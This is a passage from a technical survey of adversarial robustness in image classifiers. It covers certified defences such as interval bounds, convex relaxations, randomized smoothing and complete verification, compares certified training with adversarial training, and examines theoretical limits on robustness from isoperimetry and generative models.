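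Network designers can reduce the slack by choosing layers for which the product is nearly exact. For example, if every matrix preserves the length of every vector, so does their product. Altstidl and colleagues trained four architectures whose layers have small constants, usually at most 1, and added up to 10 million images from a diffusion model to the CIFAR-10 training set. Certified accuracy reached 69.05% for ℓ2 perturbations of size 36/255 (about 0.14) and 41.78% for ℓ∞ perturbations of size 8/255. These results were 3.95 and 1.39 percentage points above the previous best for deterministic certificates. Going beyond 1 million generated images helped very little, even in larger networks, whereas earlier work on adversarial training found that larger networks benefit more from extra data. This suggests that the restrictions on the layers, rather than a lack of data, now limit certified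 accuracy.

### Ignoring how neurons depend on each other

Interval bound propagation (IBP) calculates a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, one layer at a time. If the inputs to a layer have midpoints c and half-widths r, its outputs before the ReLU have midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. IBP then applies the ReLU to both ends of each interval. This takes little more computation than running the network twice, but the intervals do not record that two neurons share the same inputs.

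Consider a network with two inputs, both zero, which an attacker can change by up to ε each:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), score = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂.

The label is correct while the score is positive. At ε = 1, both sums lie between −2 and 2, so IBP allows both neurons to reach 2 at once and bounds the score between −1.5 and 2.5. Because the lower bound is negative, IBP cannot certify the label. But h₁ reaches 2 only if x₂ = 1, and h₂ only if x₂ = −1. Since h₁ + h₂ never exceeds 2, the score actually lies between 0.5 and 2.5, and no attack succeeds.

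A convex relaxation keeps more information, because it relates each neuron to the inputs. It replaces the bent graph of the ReLU with the smallest convex set that contains it, a triangle. For these neurons, the top edge of the triangle gives

h₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 and h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2.

Adding the two inequalities cancels x₂ and leaves h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. The lowest possible score is then −0.5, so the relaxation also fails to certify the input.

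| Method | Largest h₁ + h₂ at ε = 1 | Tolerated ℓ∞ size |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 4 | 0.63 |
| Triangles | 3 | 0.83 |
| Exact | 2 | 1.25 |

The triangle is the tightest convex set for a single neuron, so no method that relaxes each neuron separately can prove that the total is below 3 here. Salman and colleagues (2019) called this limit the convex relaxation barrier. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues, 2023) reports that Salman and colleagues found very loose bounds for trained networks even with the best such relaxation. A method can get past the barrier by treating neurons jointly, for example by adding the constraint h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2, or by considering the "on" and "off" cases separately.

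The triangles lose accuracy only at unstable neurons, which some allowed perturbations switch on and others switch off. A neuron that stays on is linear and one that stays off outputs zero, so neither needs a relaxation. As ε grows, more neurons become unstable and the triangles get larger, so a relaxation can be nearly exact for small perturbations and useless for large ones.

### Smoothing and the worst possible classifier

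In randomized smoothing, the smoothed classifier returns the label that the original network gives most often to copies of the input with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability of the most common label under the noise and p_B the probability of the next one. The smoothed classifier keeps its label under every ℓ2 perturbation smaller than

(σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the Gaussian probability Φ. Since p_B is at most 1 − p_A, a simpler and never larger radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the simpler radius is 0.64.

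The formula assumes the worst classifier consistent with the observed probabilities. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes this classifier as one that gives label A to everything on one side of a flat boundary. The boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p_A) away from x, and when an attacker moves x onto it, p_A falls to ½. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (2021) calls a certificate tight if, for every value of p_A, some classifier attains the certified radius. By this definition the Gaussian certificate is tight, and for a linear classifier it is exact, like the certificate for two Gaussian classes with equal noise.

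A network's boundary may have a very different shape. Suppose the network gives label A inside a ball centred on x in 100 dimensions and another label outside it, with p_A again 0.9. The noise typically has length 10σ, so the ball's radius must be slightly larger, about 10.9σ.

| | Multiple of σ |
|---|---|
| Smallest perturbation that changes the original network's label | 10.9 |
| Smallest perturbation that changes the smoothed classifier's label | 4.4 |
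| Certified radius | 1.28 |

The certificate has a slack of 3.4, because a ball and a half-space can have the same p_A. The drop from 10.9 to 4.4 occurs because smoothing makes the classifier in this example less robust, so it does not count as slack. An experimenter therefore has to attack the smoothed classifier, because attacking the original network would show a much larger gap that has little to do with the theorem.

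#### What sampling adds

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so the experimenter estimates it from N noisy copies of the input and uses a lower confidence bound, usually the Clopper–Pearson bound. If the bound may be wrong with probability α and all N copies receive the same label, the bound is α^(1/N). This caps the certified radius, even for an input whose label never changes under noise. For α = 0.1%, the caps are:

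| Noisy copies | Lower bound on p_A | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.966 | 1.83σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |

Estimating p_A from samples also reduces smaller radii. If 180 of 200 copies receive label A, the lower bound on p_A is about 0.82 and the radius falls from 1.28σ to 0.91σ. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* uses 200 copies and σ = 0.25, so at this confidence level it could not certify any radius above 0.46. Using more copies would raise this limit.

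The formula with two probabilities can help when no label has a majority. With p_A = 0.4 and p_B = 0.1, it certifies a radius of 0.51σ, whereas the simpler formula certifies nothing. *Position* (2025) writes the formula with a lower bound for one class and an upper bound for its rival, so the experimenter needs both. Because the rival is not known in advance, Delattre and colleagues say the permitted error α must be divided among all the classes, such as the 1,000 in ImageNet. They divide it fewer ways by grouping the classes that rarely occur. They also say that better intervals do not fully explain the gap between certified and measured robustness, so they add a Lipschitz bound on the original network to the certificate. This rules out the worst-case half-space, whose output jumps at the boundary.

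Cullen, Montague and colleagues, in *Double Bubble, Toil and Trouble*, try to enlarge the radius at x by using certificates at nearby points. If a point at distance d from x has a certified radius r and the same label, x is safe up to r − d. They report larger radii for more than 80% of Tiny ImageNet images, with an average increase of 5%. However, the half-space argument, applied in reverse, shows that the certified radius can grow by at most d over a distance d, so with exact probabilities r − d never exceeds the radius at x. A single neighbour can therefore help only through sampling error or because pixel values have a limited range. Combining the regions around several neighbours can enlarge the radius even without these effects. At p_A = 0.9, one standard error from the 1,000 copies used for Tiny ImageNet changes the radius by about 4%, so part of the reported gain may be sampling error.

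### Settling small networks exactly

Complete verification removes the slack by splitting the problem into cases until the bounds are tight enough. Branch and bound, the most common method, starts with a relaxation. If the relaxation proves nothing, the verifier picks an unstable neuron, treats its "on" and "off" states as separate cases and calculates new bounds for each.

In the example with two neurons, the verifier could split h₁ first. If h₁ is off, h₂ alone can reach at most 2, so the score is at least 0.5, which proves this case. If h₁ is on, the triangle for h₂ still allows a total of 3, so the verifier also splits h₂. With h₂ off, the total is x₁ + x₂, and with both on, it is 2x₁. Neither can exceed 2. Together, the three cases prove that the input is robust, which the relaxation alone could not do.

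The number of cases can double with each unstable neuron, and the general problem is NP-complete for networks of this kind. Progress therefore comes from faster bounds and better choices of what to split. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) ranked seven tools on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, including networks for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The winner, α,β-CROWN, runs branch and bound on a graphics processor, adds constraints that link several neurons, and uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks. Its developers report that a new technique more than halved the problem size and running time for verifying networks that certify the stability of control systems.

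A tool that is complete in theory can still run out of time. In the 2025 competition, the time limits for each benchmark could total at most six hours, for example 100 inputs at 3.6 minutes each. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, got nothing for a timeout and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers could check a counterexample by running the network once, but they had no equally simple way to check a proof. If a tool wrongly reported an input as robust and no other tool found a counterexample, the error could go unnoticed.

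Complete verification can separate the part of a measured gap that comes from a loose relaxation from the part that comes from a weak attack, even if the verifier times out on some inputs. For example, suppose a relaxation certifies 50% of test inputs and accuracy under attack is 80%. A complete verifier proves that 68% are robust, finds errors or counterexamples for 30% and times out on 2%. True robust accuracy is then between 68% and 70%, so 18 to 20 points of the 30-point gap come from the relaxation and 10 to 12 from the attack.

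### Training for a certificate

Certified training makes a network easier to certify by lowering an upper bound on the worst-case loss, calculated from intervals or relaxations. Adversarial training instead lowers the loss at the worst perturbation an attack can find, which is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The upper bound can fall because the network becomes more robust, or because it has fewer unstable neurons and smaller weights, which tighten the bound but may leave a worse decision boundary.

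De Bartolomeis and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on synthetic and image data. Their synthetic inputs lie on two concentric spheres in 10 dimensions, one for each class. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 100 neurons on 500 points and tested them on 10,000. For certified training they used COAP, a convex relaxation tighter than intervals.

In most of these tests, the spheres' radii differed by 20. A boundary halfway between the spheres is 10 away from every input, so perfect accuracy is possible for all ℓ2 perturbations smaller than 10. The gap in robust error between the two methods still widened steadily as ε grew. Class overlap, which limits certified accuracy on some data, cannot be the cause.

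They then varied two other properties:

- **The distance between the classes.** With ε fixed at 4, certified training fell further behind as the spheres moved closer together. Its standard error was up to 30 percentage points higher than that of adversarial training, and its robust error up to 35 points higher. They ran this test only on the spheres, because changing the distance is not feasible for photographs.
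- **The direction of the perturbations.** The attacker could move each input by up to 5, but only along one of k random perpendicular directions. As k increased, the gap on the spheres grew to as much as 25 points in standard error and 45 in robust error. In the same test on CIFAR-10, with moves of up to 2.5, it reached up to 15 and 5 points.

With more directions, it is more likely that one of them points towards the other sphere. In 10 dimensions, the average cosine between the best available direction and the shortest path to the boundary is about 0.26 for one direction and 0.61 for ten. A search along k lines finds the worst perturbation exactly, so the 45-point difference is a difference in true robust accuracy, not a failure of the attack.

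De Bartolomeis and colleagues suggest that unstable neurons explain the pattern. The number of unstable neurons rose with the perturbation size, with the number of directions and as the classes moved closer together. More unstable neurons make the relaxation looser, so it can extend across the correct boundary even when the real perturbations do not, and training then penalises a network that is already right. This explanation is plausible, but they acknowledge that they could not vary the number of unstable neurons alone.

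The main comparison on images uses networks trained with four relaxation methods and attacked with AutoAttack. The table gives accuracy under attack, with the best certified method in each row.

| Data and perturbation size | Adversarial training | Best certified training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.1 | 97.9% | 98.3% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.4 | 67.9% | 89.6% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 0.75 | 96.5% | 90.0% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 1.25 | 90.8% | 69.8% |
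| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | 62.2% | 57.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 30.2% | 32.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 36/255 | 70.2% | 55.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 72/255 | 61.4% | 37.0% |

Certified training is clearly worse for ℓ2 perturbations, but it is better for large ℓ∞ perturbations and, on MNIST, for every ℓ∞ size tested. The paper's title is therefore too general. The figures in the table are less certain than those for the restricted directions, because AutoAttack may miss more adversarial examples for one network than for another.

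When training against large ℓ∞ perturbations, the loosest relaxation, based on intervals, often gives better networks than tighter ones because its loss is easier to minimise. De Bartolomeis and colleagues found the opposite for ℓ2 perturbations and small ℓ∞ ones, where COAP, a tighter relaxation, did best on CIFAR-10.

### Later results for certified training

De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, tested whether certified training can improve accuracy under attack. Their main method, Exp-IBP, combines the loss under an attack with the loss from interval bounds, and a coefficient between 0 and 1 sets the balance. They chose this coefficient to maximise accuracy under attack, whereas earlier work had usually maximised certified accuracy.

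In fast adversarial training, networks trained against a single-step attack such as FGSM can suddenly lose nearly all their accuracy under PGD while still resisting that attack. Exp-IBP prevented this collapse, and in some settings it matched or beat training with five-step PGD. On CIFAR-10, with shallower networks and longer training, pure interval training beat ten-step PGD training for large ℓ∞ perturbations.

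These results counter the claim that training for a certificate necessarily reduces robustness. They do not contradict the findings on small or ℓ2 perturbations, because De Palma and colleagues studied only ℓ∞ attacks and found an advantage for certified training in a limited set of conditions. The networks that did best were also fairly small, and adversarial training has more of an advantage on large networks.

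Certified accuracies and accuracies under attack from different papers can be compared, with some care. The table also includes the best CIFAR-10 result under ℓ2 attack among the 17 networks that *GREAT Score* lists from RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack.

| CIFAR-10 network | Perturbation size | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOT (Altstidl and colleagues) | ℓ2 0.14 | 69.05% | – |
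| Adversarially trained (De Bartolomeis and colleagues) | ℓ2 0.14 | – | 70.2% |
| Best of the 17 from RobustBench | ℓ2 0.5 | – | 82.3% |
| SortNet (Altstidl and colleagues) | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 41.78% | – |
| Adversarially trained (De Bartolomeis and colleagues) | ℓ∞ 8/255 | – | 30.2% |

SortNet's certified accuracy is higher than the attacked accuracy of the adversarially trained network at the same ℓ∞ size. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy and attacked accuracy is an upper bound, so SortNet is more robust on the test images. SortNet reached a certified accuracy of 39.72% without generated data, so such data are not the reason. But the adversarially trained network is small and far from the best of its kind.

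For ℓ2 perturbations, the strongest adversarially trained network keeps 82.3% accuracy under attacks more than three times as large as those LOT's certificate covers. Its accuracy under attacks of the smaller size must be at least as high, so it exceeds LOT's certified accuracy by at least 13 points. Without an attack on LOT or a certificate for the other network, we cannot tell how much of this gap is a real difference in robustness.

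### Averaging a guarantee over generated inputs

*GREAT Score* proposes a single number for a classifier's average robustness. It draws images from a generator and, for each image, subtracts the classifier's highest confidence in a wrong class from its confidence in the correct one. It replaces negative differences with zero, multiplies by √(π/2), or about 1.25, and averages the results. The paper presents this average as a lower bound on the mean ℓ2 perturbation needed to change a label, and each image's value as a certified radius for that image.

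Neither claim holds in general, because the formula does not account for how quickly the confidence changes with the input. Multiplying all of a network's raw scores by a large constant pushes its confidence towards 1 without moving its decision boundary. A correctly classified image very close to the boundary would then receive a "certified" radius of nearly 1.25.

Gaussian data give a counterexample for the average too. Suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian, the label is the sign of the first entry, and the classifier is always right with a confidence of 1. The mean distance to the boundary is √(2/π), or 0.80, but the score is 1.25. The proof takes a theorem about shifts of the generator's random input and applies it to shifts of the image. Even where this step is valid, it shows only that the average confidence gap stays positive when every image receives the same shift, but an attacker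 can choose a different perturbation for each image.

In the paper's tests, the scores were below the perturbation sizes found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest successful perturbation. But an attack gives only an upper bound on the smallest size, so a score below that bound could still be too high. The score is more useful for ranking networks quickly. After the researchers tuned how it converts a network's raw outputs into confidences, its rank correlation with RobustBench on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.66 to 0.90. The same tuning raised one network's score from 0.124 to 1.116 without changing any of the network's predicted labels.

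## Limits that hold for every classifier, compared with trained classifiers

A certificate is a lower bound on one classifier's robustness, and a limit is an upper bound on the robustness of every classifier. A weak attack leaves measured accuracy too high, so the gap between the guarantee and measured accuracy looks larger than it is, and the gap between measured accuracy and the limit looks smaller. Numbers below without a named source are new calculations from the published formulas.

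### Why most inputs are close to an error

The error set of a classifier is the set of inputs it gets wrong. As long as small perturbations leave the correct label unchanged, an attack of ℓ2 size ε can succeed only on inputs in the error set or within ε of it. Robust accuracy is one minus the probability of those inputs. A theorem that gives a lower bound on this probability for every classifier therefore also gives an upper bound on robust accuracy.

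Isoperimetric inequalities are theorems of this kind. The oldest one states that a circle has the shortest boundary of all plane figures with the same area. For inputs with a standard Gaussian distribution, the extreme shape is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Of all sets with a given probability, a half-space gains the least when it expands by a distance ε. If its probability is e, its boundary lies Φ⁻¹(1 − e) from the centre, and the expansion moves the boundary ε closer. Every classifier with error rate e therefore satisfies

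R(ε) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − e) − ε).

With an error rate of 1%, robust accuracy is at most 91% at ε = 1, 63% at ε = 2 and 25% at ε = 3. A classifier reaches these limits only if its errors form a single half-space. If the same 1% consists of two opposite half-spaces with 0.5% each, robust accuracy at ε = 2 is 44% instead of 63%.

The formula does not include the number of dimensions, but the length of a typical input grows as that number increases. In 10,000 dimensions, a standard Gaussian input has a length of about 100, and a perturbation of length 2.3 is enough to reach an error from at least half of all inputs.

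### The concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested this argument in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, using data they could sample without limit. Each input lies on one of two spheres centered at the origin, with radius 1 or 1.3, and the classifier has to identify which sphere. They used 500 dimensions in the main experiments.

On a sphere, the extreme shape is a cap, the part cut off by a flat plane. Most of a high-dimensional sphere's area lies close to its equator, so even a small cap has to reach almost that far. In n dimensions, a single coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere is roughly Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√n. A cap with 1% of the area in 500 dimensions therefore begins only 0.104 above the equator. The mean distance from a random point to the nearest error can be at most about

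Φ⁻¹(1 − e)/√n.

| Error rate on the inner sphere | Largest possible mean distance, 500 dimensions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.104 |
| 0.1% | 0.138 |
| 0.01% | 0.166 |
| 1 in a million | 0.213 |

Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million, a factor of 10,000, only doubles the distance. (The published proof contains an extra factor of √2 in the distance to a cap. The curve that Gilmer and colleagues plot omits it, and it matches distances they measured to actual caps.)

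To compare trained networks with this limit, Gilmer and colleagues used three architectures: a ReLU network with two hidden layers, another with eight layers and 29 million parameters, and a "quadratic network", which squares its hidden values. They trained each on 1,000, 5,000, 10,000, 100,000 or unlimited examples, four times per setting, for a total of 60 models. They estimated the error rate from a million samples at several points during training. They estimated the mean distance by running PGD from 100 random inputs, rescaling the input after every step so that it stayed on its sphere and kept its label.

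The measured distances were close to the optimum for all three architectures. A few were slightly above it, which can happen because the estimates are noisy and PGD does not always find the nearest error. When PGD misses the nearest error, it overestimates the distance, so the networks may be somewhat further from the optimum than the plot suggests.

#### Why the limit is nearly tight here

The only inequality in the argument is the isoperimetric one, and an error set can come close to the limit it sets without being a cap. For a smooth score, the distance to the boundary is roughly the margin divided by the length of the gradient, and the error rate depends on the margin divided by the score's standard deviation over the sphere. A linear score reaches the limit because its error set is a cap. The error set of a quadratic score with many unequal coefficients looks nothing like a cap, but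 the same rough estimate gives 71% of the limit.

The data on the sphere also spread out equally in every direction, so the direction in which an error set lies does not affect its distance from the data.

#### The network with no observed errors

The study's most quoted numbers come from a different test. Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million examples, and it correctly classified all 20 million fresh points, 10 million from each sphere. PGD still found errors on the inner sphere at a mean distance of 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

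This network's error rate is unknown, so the network does not show that the limit is tight. If its distance of 0.18 were optimal, its error rate would be about 3 in 100,000, and the inner-sphere sample of 10 million points should have contained nearly 300 errors. It contained none, so the error rate is below 3 in 10 million at 95% confidence, and the limit for this network is at least 0.22 and could be much higher. The plot of the 60 models also leaves out the more accurate networks, which made no errors in a million samples, so the evidence for near-optimal distances covers only networks with a measurable error rate.

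An attacker who may leave the sphere has an easier task. A point x on the inner sphere and the point 1.3x on the outer one are 0.3 apart, and the label has to change somewhere between them, so no classifier can tolerate perturbations larger than 0.15 on average over such pairs. In 500 dimensions, this limit is stricter than the isoperimetric one for error rates below about 0.04%, so the distance between the spheres matters more than the error rate for classifiers that accurate.

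### Classifiers without errors

The limit disappears when the error rate is zero, because the set of errors is then empty and has no neighbourhood, and Φ⁻¹(1) is infinite. On the spheres, a classifier that checks whether the length of x exceeds 1.15 has zero error and withstands every ℓ2 perturbation smaller than 0.15.

The quadratic network's boundary is an ellipsoid with one coefficient per dimension. The network can learn to make no errors, which happens exactly when all 500 coefficients lie between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. All of them did after training on 50 million examples, but most did not after training on one million. For the network trained on one million, Gilmer and colleagues report 325 wrong coefficients and an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰ in the text, but 394 and 10⁻¹¹ in a caption. Random sampling finds no errors because the effects of coefficients that are too large and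 too small cancel out for a random input. An attacker can cause an error by shifting the input towards the directions with wrong coefficients.

Training does not reliably preserve an error-free rule either. When the quadratic network started from a perfect setting, adversarial examples appeared again after 1,000 steps of further training. Its average loss still fell, because errors this rare barely affect it.

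Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018), in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, prove that another method works on the same data without using the length of x directly. They connect any two training points that are closer than a threshold and compute features from the eigenvectors of the resulting graph. In high dimensions, two random points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart, two on the outer sphere about 1.84, and one from each about 1.64. A threshold slightly above 1.41 therefore joins the inner points into one group and leaves every outer point isolated. (A nearest-neighbour classifier fails here, because outer points are closer to inner points than to one another.)

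Garg and colleagues' theorem covers perturbations up to an eighth of the distance between the spheres, or 0.0375 for a radius of 1.3. It allows a share of exceptions that shrinks exponentially with the dimension but grows with the number of training points, and it doesn't specify the constants. The exceptions matter in 500 dimensions. With 1,000 inner training points, an attacker who can shift inputs by up to 0.0375 could move about 63% of outer inputs close enough to some inner point to join its group. With 10 training points, the share is about 1%, and in 2,000 dimensions it is negligible in both cases. Garg and colleagues did not test the method on the spheres.

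### A limit for more general distributions

Dohmatob (2019), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, extends the argument to any class whose distribution satisfies a "transportation-cost inequality". Gaussians satisfy it, as do uniform distributions on spheres and the outputs of smooth generators with Gaussian inputs. Let σ be the noise level of the class and e the classifier's error rate on it. The limit begins at the critical size

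ε\* = σ√(2 ln(1/e)),

and for larger ℓ2 perturbations robust accuracy is at most exp(−(ε − ε\*)²/2σ²). It can also never exceed clean accuracy.

A linear classifier on Gaussian data is a good test of this formula because its error set is a half-space and its robust accuracy is known exactly. For a classifier with 97.7% clean accuracy, the critical size is 2.75σ.

| ℓ2 size | Dohmatob's limit | True robust accuracy |
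|---|---|---|
| σ | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 2σ | 97.7% | 50% |
| 2.75σ | 97.7% | 23% |
| 4σ | 46% | 2.3% |
| 5σ | 8% | 0.1% |

Because the classifier has the most favourable error set possible, this gap comes entirely from the inequality, which replaces the Gaussian probability with a simpler exponential. Dohmatob treats √(2 ln(1/e)) as an approximation to Φ⁻¹(1 − e), but their values here are 2.75 and 2. They differ by only 11% at an error rate of one in a million. For the spheres in 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, his formula allows a mean distance of 0.19, against 0.104 for a cap. The general theorem covers more distributions, but it gives much weaker bounds for these two.

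The version for ℓ∞ attacks has a more serious problem, which is that it does not hold for every classifier. Dohmatob divides the critical size by √n, as if the worst ℓ2 perturbation always spread evenly over all n entries. One counterexample has two Gaussian classes in 100 dimensions with σ = 1, whose means differ only in the first entry, where they are 2 and −2. The classifier that checks the sign of this entry has 97.7% clean accuracy. At an ℓ∞ size of 0.4, the printed formula limits its robust accuracy to 46%, but the true value is Φ(1.6), or 94.5%. The ℓ2 theorem directly implies a valid ℓ∞ limit if the critical size is left undivided, at 2.75 in this example.

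#### The simulated test

Dohmatob tested the ℓ∞ version on two Gaussian classes with means η and −η in every entry and noise of standard deviation 1. The classifier was a ReLU network with hidden layers of 200 and 100 neurons. The dimension is 1,000 in the text but 10,000 in the plot's caption, and the network's stated input size matches the dimension in each place, so it doesn't show which is correct. The predicted critical size would be 3.2 times larger in 1,000 dimensions than in 10,000. For an error rate of 1%, it would be 0.096 in 1,000 dimensions and 0.030 in 10,000.

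He reports that accuracy falls slowly up to the critical size and very quickly beyond it, as the theory predicts. Dividing by √n is reasonable for these data because the signal is spread evenly over the entries, so the test could not have exposed the error in the general formula.

The caption also gives η = 1. If η is the mean of each entry, a classifier that averages the entries would be correct on practically every input and would keep at least 99.9% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.9. A network that fails under much smaller attacks would then be far from the best possible, even though it satisfies a limit based on its own error rate.

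Dohmatob also found a similar curve for a network with 98% accuracy on MNIST and suggested that the theory may apply to such images. The similarity is weak evidence, because accuracy falls under attack for almost any classifier, and only a classifier whose accuracy stayed above the limit could contradict the theory.

### Images from learned generators

The distribution of photographs is unknown, so a trained generator is used as a stand-in. It turns a latent vector drawn from a standard Gaussian into an image. The isoperimetric inequality applies exactly in the latent space, but the experimenter must also know how far a small latent change can move the image to extend the limit to images.

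Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, derive a limit on how far an image can be from one with a different predicted label. It counts changes of label instead of errors, so it also applies to error-free classifiers. All classes share one latent space here, and some boundary has to run through it. With K equally common classes, the share of latent vectors within distance t of a label change is at least

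K[Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/K) + t) − (1 − 1/K)].

For ten classes, the bound reaches 25% at t = 0.158. A latent vector with 100 entries has a typical length of 10, so moving it by 1.6% of its length is enough to change the label of at least a quarter of the images.

If the generator never stretches a latent change by more than a factor L, a latent change of size t changes the image by at most L·t. The latent limit is exact if the classifier divides the latent space with a single flat boundary, and the image limit is exact if the generator also stretches every change equally. Other divisions can be far more fragile, such as the checkerboard pattern in latent space that Fawzi and colleagues describe. With 100 latent dimensions, a change of 0.01 can alter the label of at least 63% of inputs under the checkerboard, compared with 0.8% for a flat boundary through the centre.

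The generators were trained on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and on CIFAR-10. The table gives the size of change that is enough to alter the label of a quarter of the inputs, as a share of the typical length of the latent vector or image. The trained classifiers are a ResNet-101 for SVHN and an adversarially trained Wide ResNet for CIFAR-10.

| | SVHN, limit | SVHN, network | CIFAR-10, limit | CIFAR-10, network |
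|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the latent vector | 0.016 | 0.0066 | 0.016 | 0.0036 |
| Change to another generated image | 0.36 | 0.031 | 0.10 | 0.0083 |
| Any change in the image | 0.36 | 0.014 | 0.10 | 0.0020 |

For SVHN, the limit on arbitrary image changes is 26 times the measured value. Comparing the rows splits this ratio into three factors that multiply together. The network's boundaries in the latent space account for a factor of 2.4, and the conversion from latent changes to image changes accounts for 4.8. The third factor is 2.2, because an attacker can do better with images that the generator would never produce. For CIFAR-10, the same factors are 4.4, 2.7 and 4.2, which multiply to 50.

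The last factor is partly avoidable. Fawzi and colleagues prove that if each input is replaced with the nearest generated image before classification, the resulting classifier tolerates changes at least half as large as those the original classifier tolerates among generated images. However, finding the nearest generated image is itself a hard search problem.

#### A separate generator for each class

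The limit of Fawzi and colleagues needs different classes to be neighbours in the latent space. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, dropped that requirement by using a separate generator for each class. The classes may then be far apart and an error-free classifier may exist, so their limit again depends on the error rate. If the classifier errs on at least a share α of every class, its robust accuracy is at most

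1 + δ − Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/L),

where δ is the small share of latent vectors for which the stretching factor L may not hold.

The experiments used a generated version of MNIST and ImageNet10, a generated set of ten kinds of objects and animals at 32 × 32 pixels. Networks were trained on these images with three methods for robustness, then attacked with PGD in the ℓ2 norm. The limits assume error rates of 1.5% and 15%, close to those of the most accurate robust networks.

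| Data and ℓ2 size | Best accuracy under PGD | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Generated MNIST, 1 | 94.8% | 98.2% |
| Generated MNIST, 2 | 83.5% | 97.8% |
| Generated MNIST, 3 | 58.9% | 97.2% |
| ImageNet10, 1 | 68.5% | 83.5% |
| ImageNet10, 2 | 49.1% | 81.8% |
| ImageNet10, 3 | 27.8% | 80.0% |

The limit hardly falls as ε grows. The implied stretching factor on ImageNet10 is about 15, so an image change of 3 corresponds to a latent change of 0.2, and the error set's neighbourhood barely expands. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the inevitability of adversarial examples does not carry over from artificial distributions to real images.

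The ImageNet10 limits also assume that errors are equally common in every class. If errors fell in as few classes as possible, the limit at size 2 would rise from 81.8% to about 85%, a small change compared with the gap between the limit and the measured value of 49.1%.

### Loose limit, poor training or unrealistic images

The gap on images may exist because the limit is higher than any classifier can reach, because the training methods are poor, or because the generated images differ from real ones in ways that matter.

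Zhang and colleagues trained, tested and calculated the limit on the same generated images, so differences between generated and real images cannot explain the gaps in the table above. These differences matter only when someone applies the result to photographs. Fawzi and colleagues showed that their own limit on the mean tolerated change rises by at most δ if the real distribution lies within a Wasserstein distance δ of the generated one. This distance is the average distance by which images have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Nobody knows δ for real photographs. A practical check is to attack one network on both real and generated images and compare the results, although similar accuracy would not prove that the two distributions have the same limit.

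The limit is probably loose, partly because Zhang and colleagues use the largest stretching factor for every image and direction, whereas most changes stretch less. Gilmer and colleagues found another reason in MNIST, whose images vary much more in some directions than in others. They constructed a half-space along the direction of greatest variation that contains 1% of the images and lies at a mean distance of 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network had a similar error rate, 0.7%, but its errors lay at a mean distance of only 1.3. To be as robust as possible on such data, a classifier would have to make all its mistakes far out in the direction of greatest variation, and nothing suggests that a trained network could do this.

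To distinguish a loose limit from poor training, Zhang and colleagues searched for adversarial examples only among generated images. For any classifier f, one can define a second classifier that repeats f's mistakes on generated images and is right everywhere else. The second classifier's robust accuracy against all perturbations equals f's robust accuracy against perturbations that produce generated images. The best possible robust accuracy therefore lies between that value and the limit.

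Measured accuracy in this restricted test was much higher than under ordinary PGD, and on ImageNet10 it came close to the limit. This suggests that poor training is the main cause. But the restricted search is difficult because the attacker must adjust the latent vector while keeping the image within ε, and the result depends on the starting point and is sensitive to a weight in the objective. If the search misses adversarial examples, the supposed lower bound is too high. The comparison classifier is also only a mathematical construction, because defining it requires the correct label of every image. It proves that better robustness is possible in principle but gives no method for learning it.

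Zhang and colleagues estimated the stretching factor by comparing each latent vector with 2,000 random neighbours and taking the largest ratio, which they acknowledge underestimates the true value. The error can be large in high dimensions. If a generator with 120 latent dimensions stretched one direction by 50 and all others by 5, this procedure would give about 17. A larger factor would raise the limit and widen the gap. The largest singular value of the generator's derivative at each latent vector would give the steepest slope there, but it would not bound the slope throughout a neighbourhood.

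A simpler generator could separate the causes more clearly. If each class generator is a linear map plus a constant, the images in each class follow a Gaussian distribution. For two equally common classes with the same covariance, the best robust accuracy can be calculated exactly. This optimum would divide the gap between the theoretical limit and a trained network's robust accuracy into two parts, the looseness of the limit and the network's shortfall from the optimum. Repeating this with increasingly nonlinear generators would show which part grows, at least until the optimum becomes too hard to calculate.

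### Limits from overlapping classes

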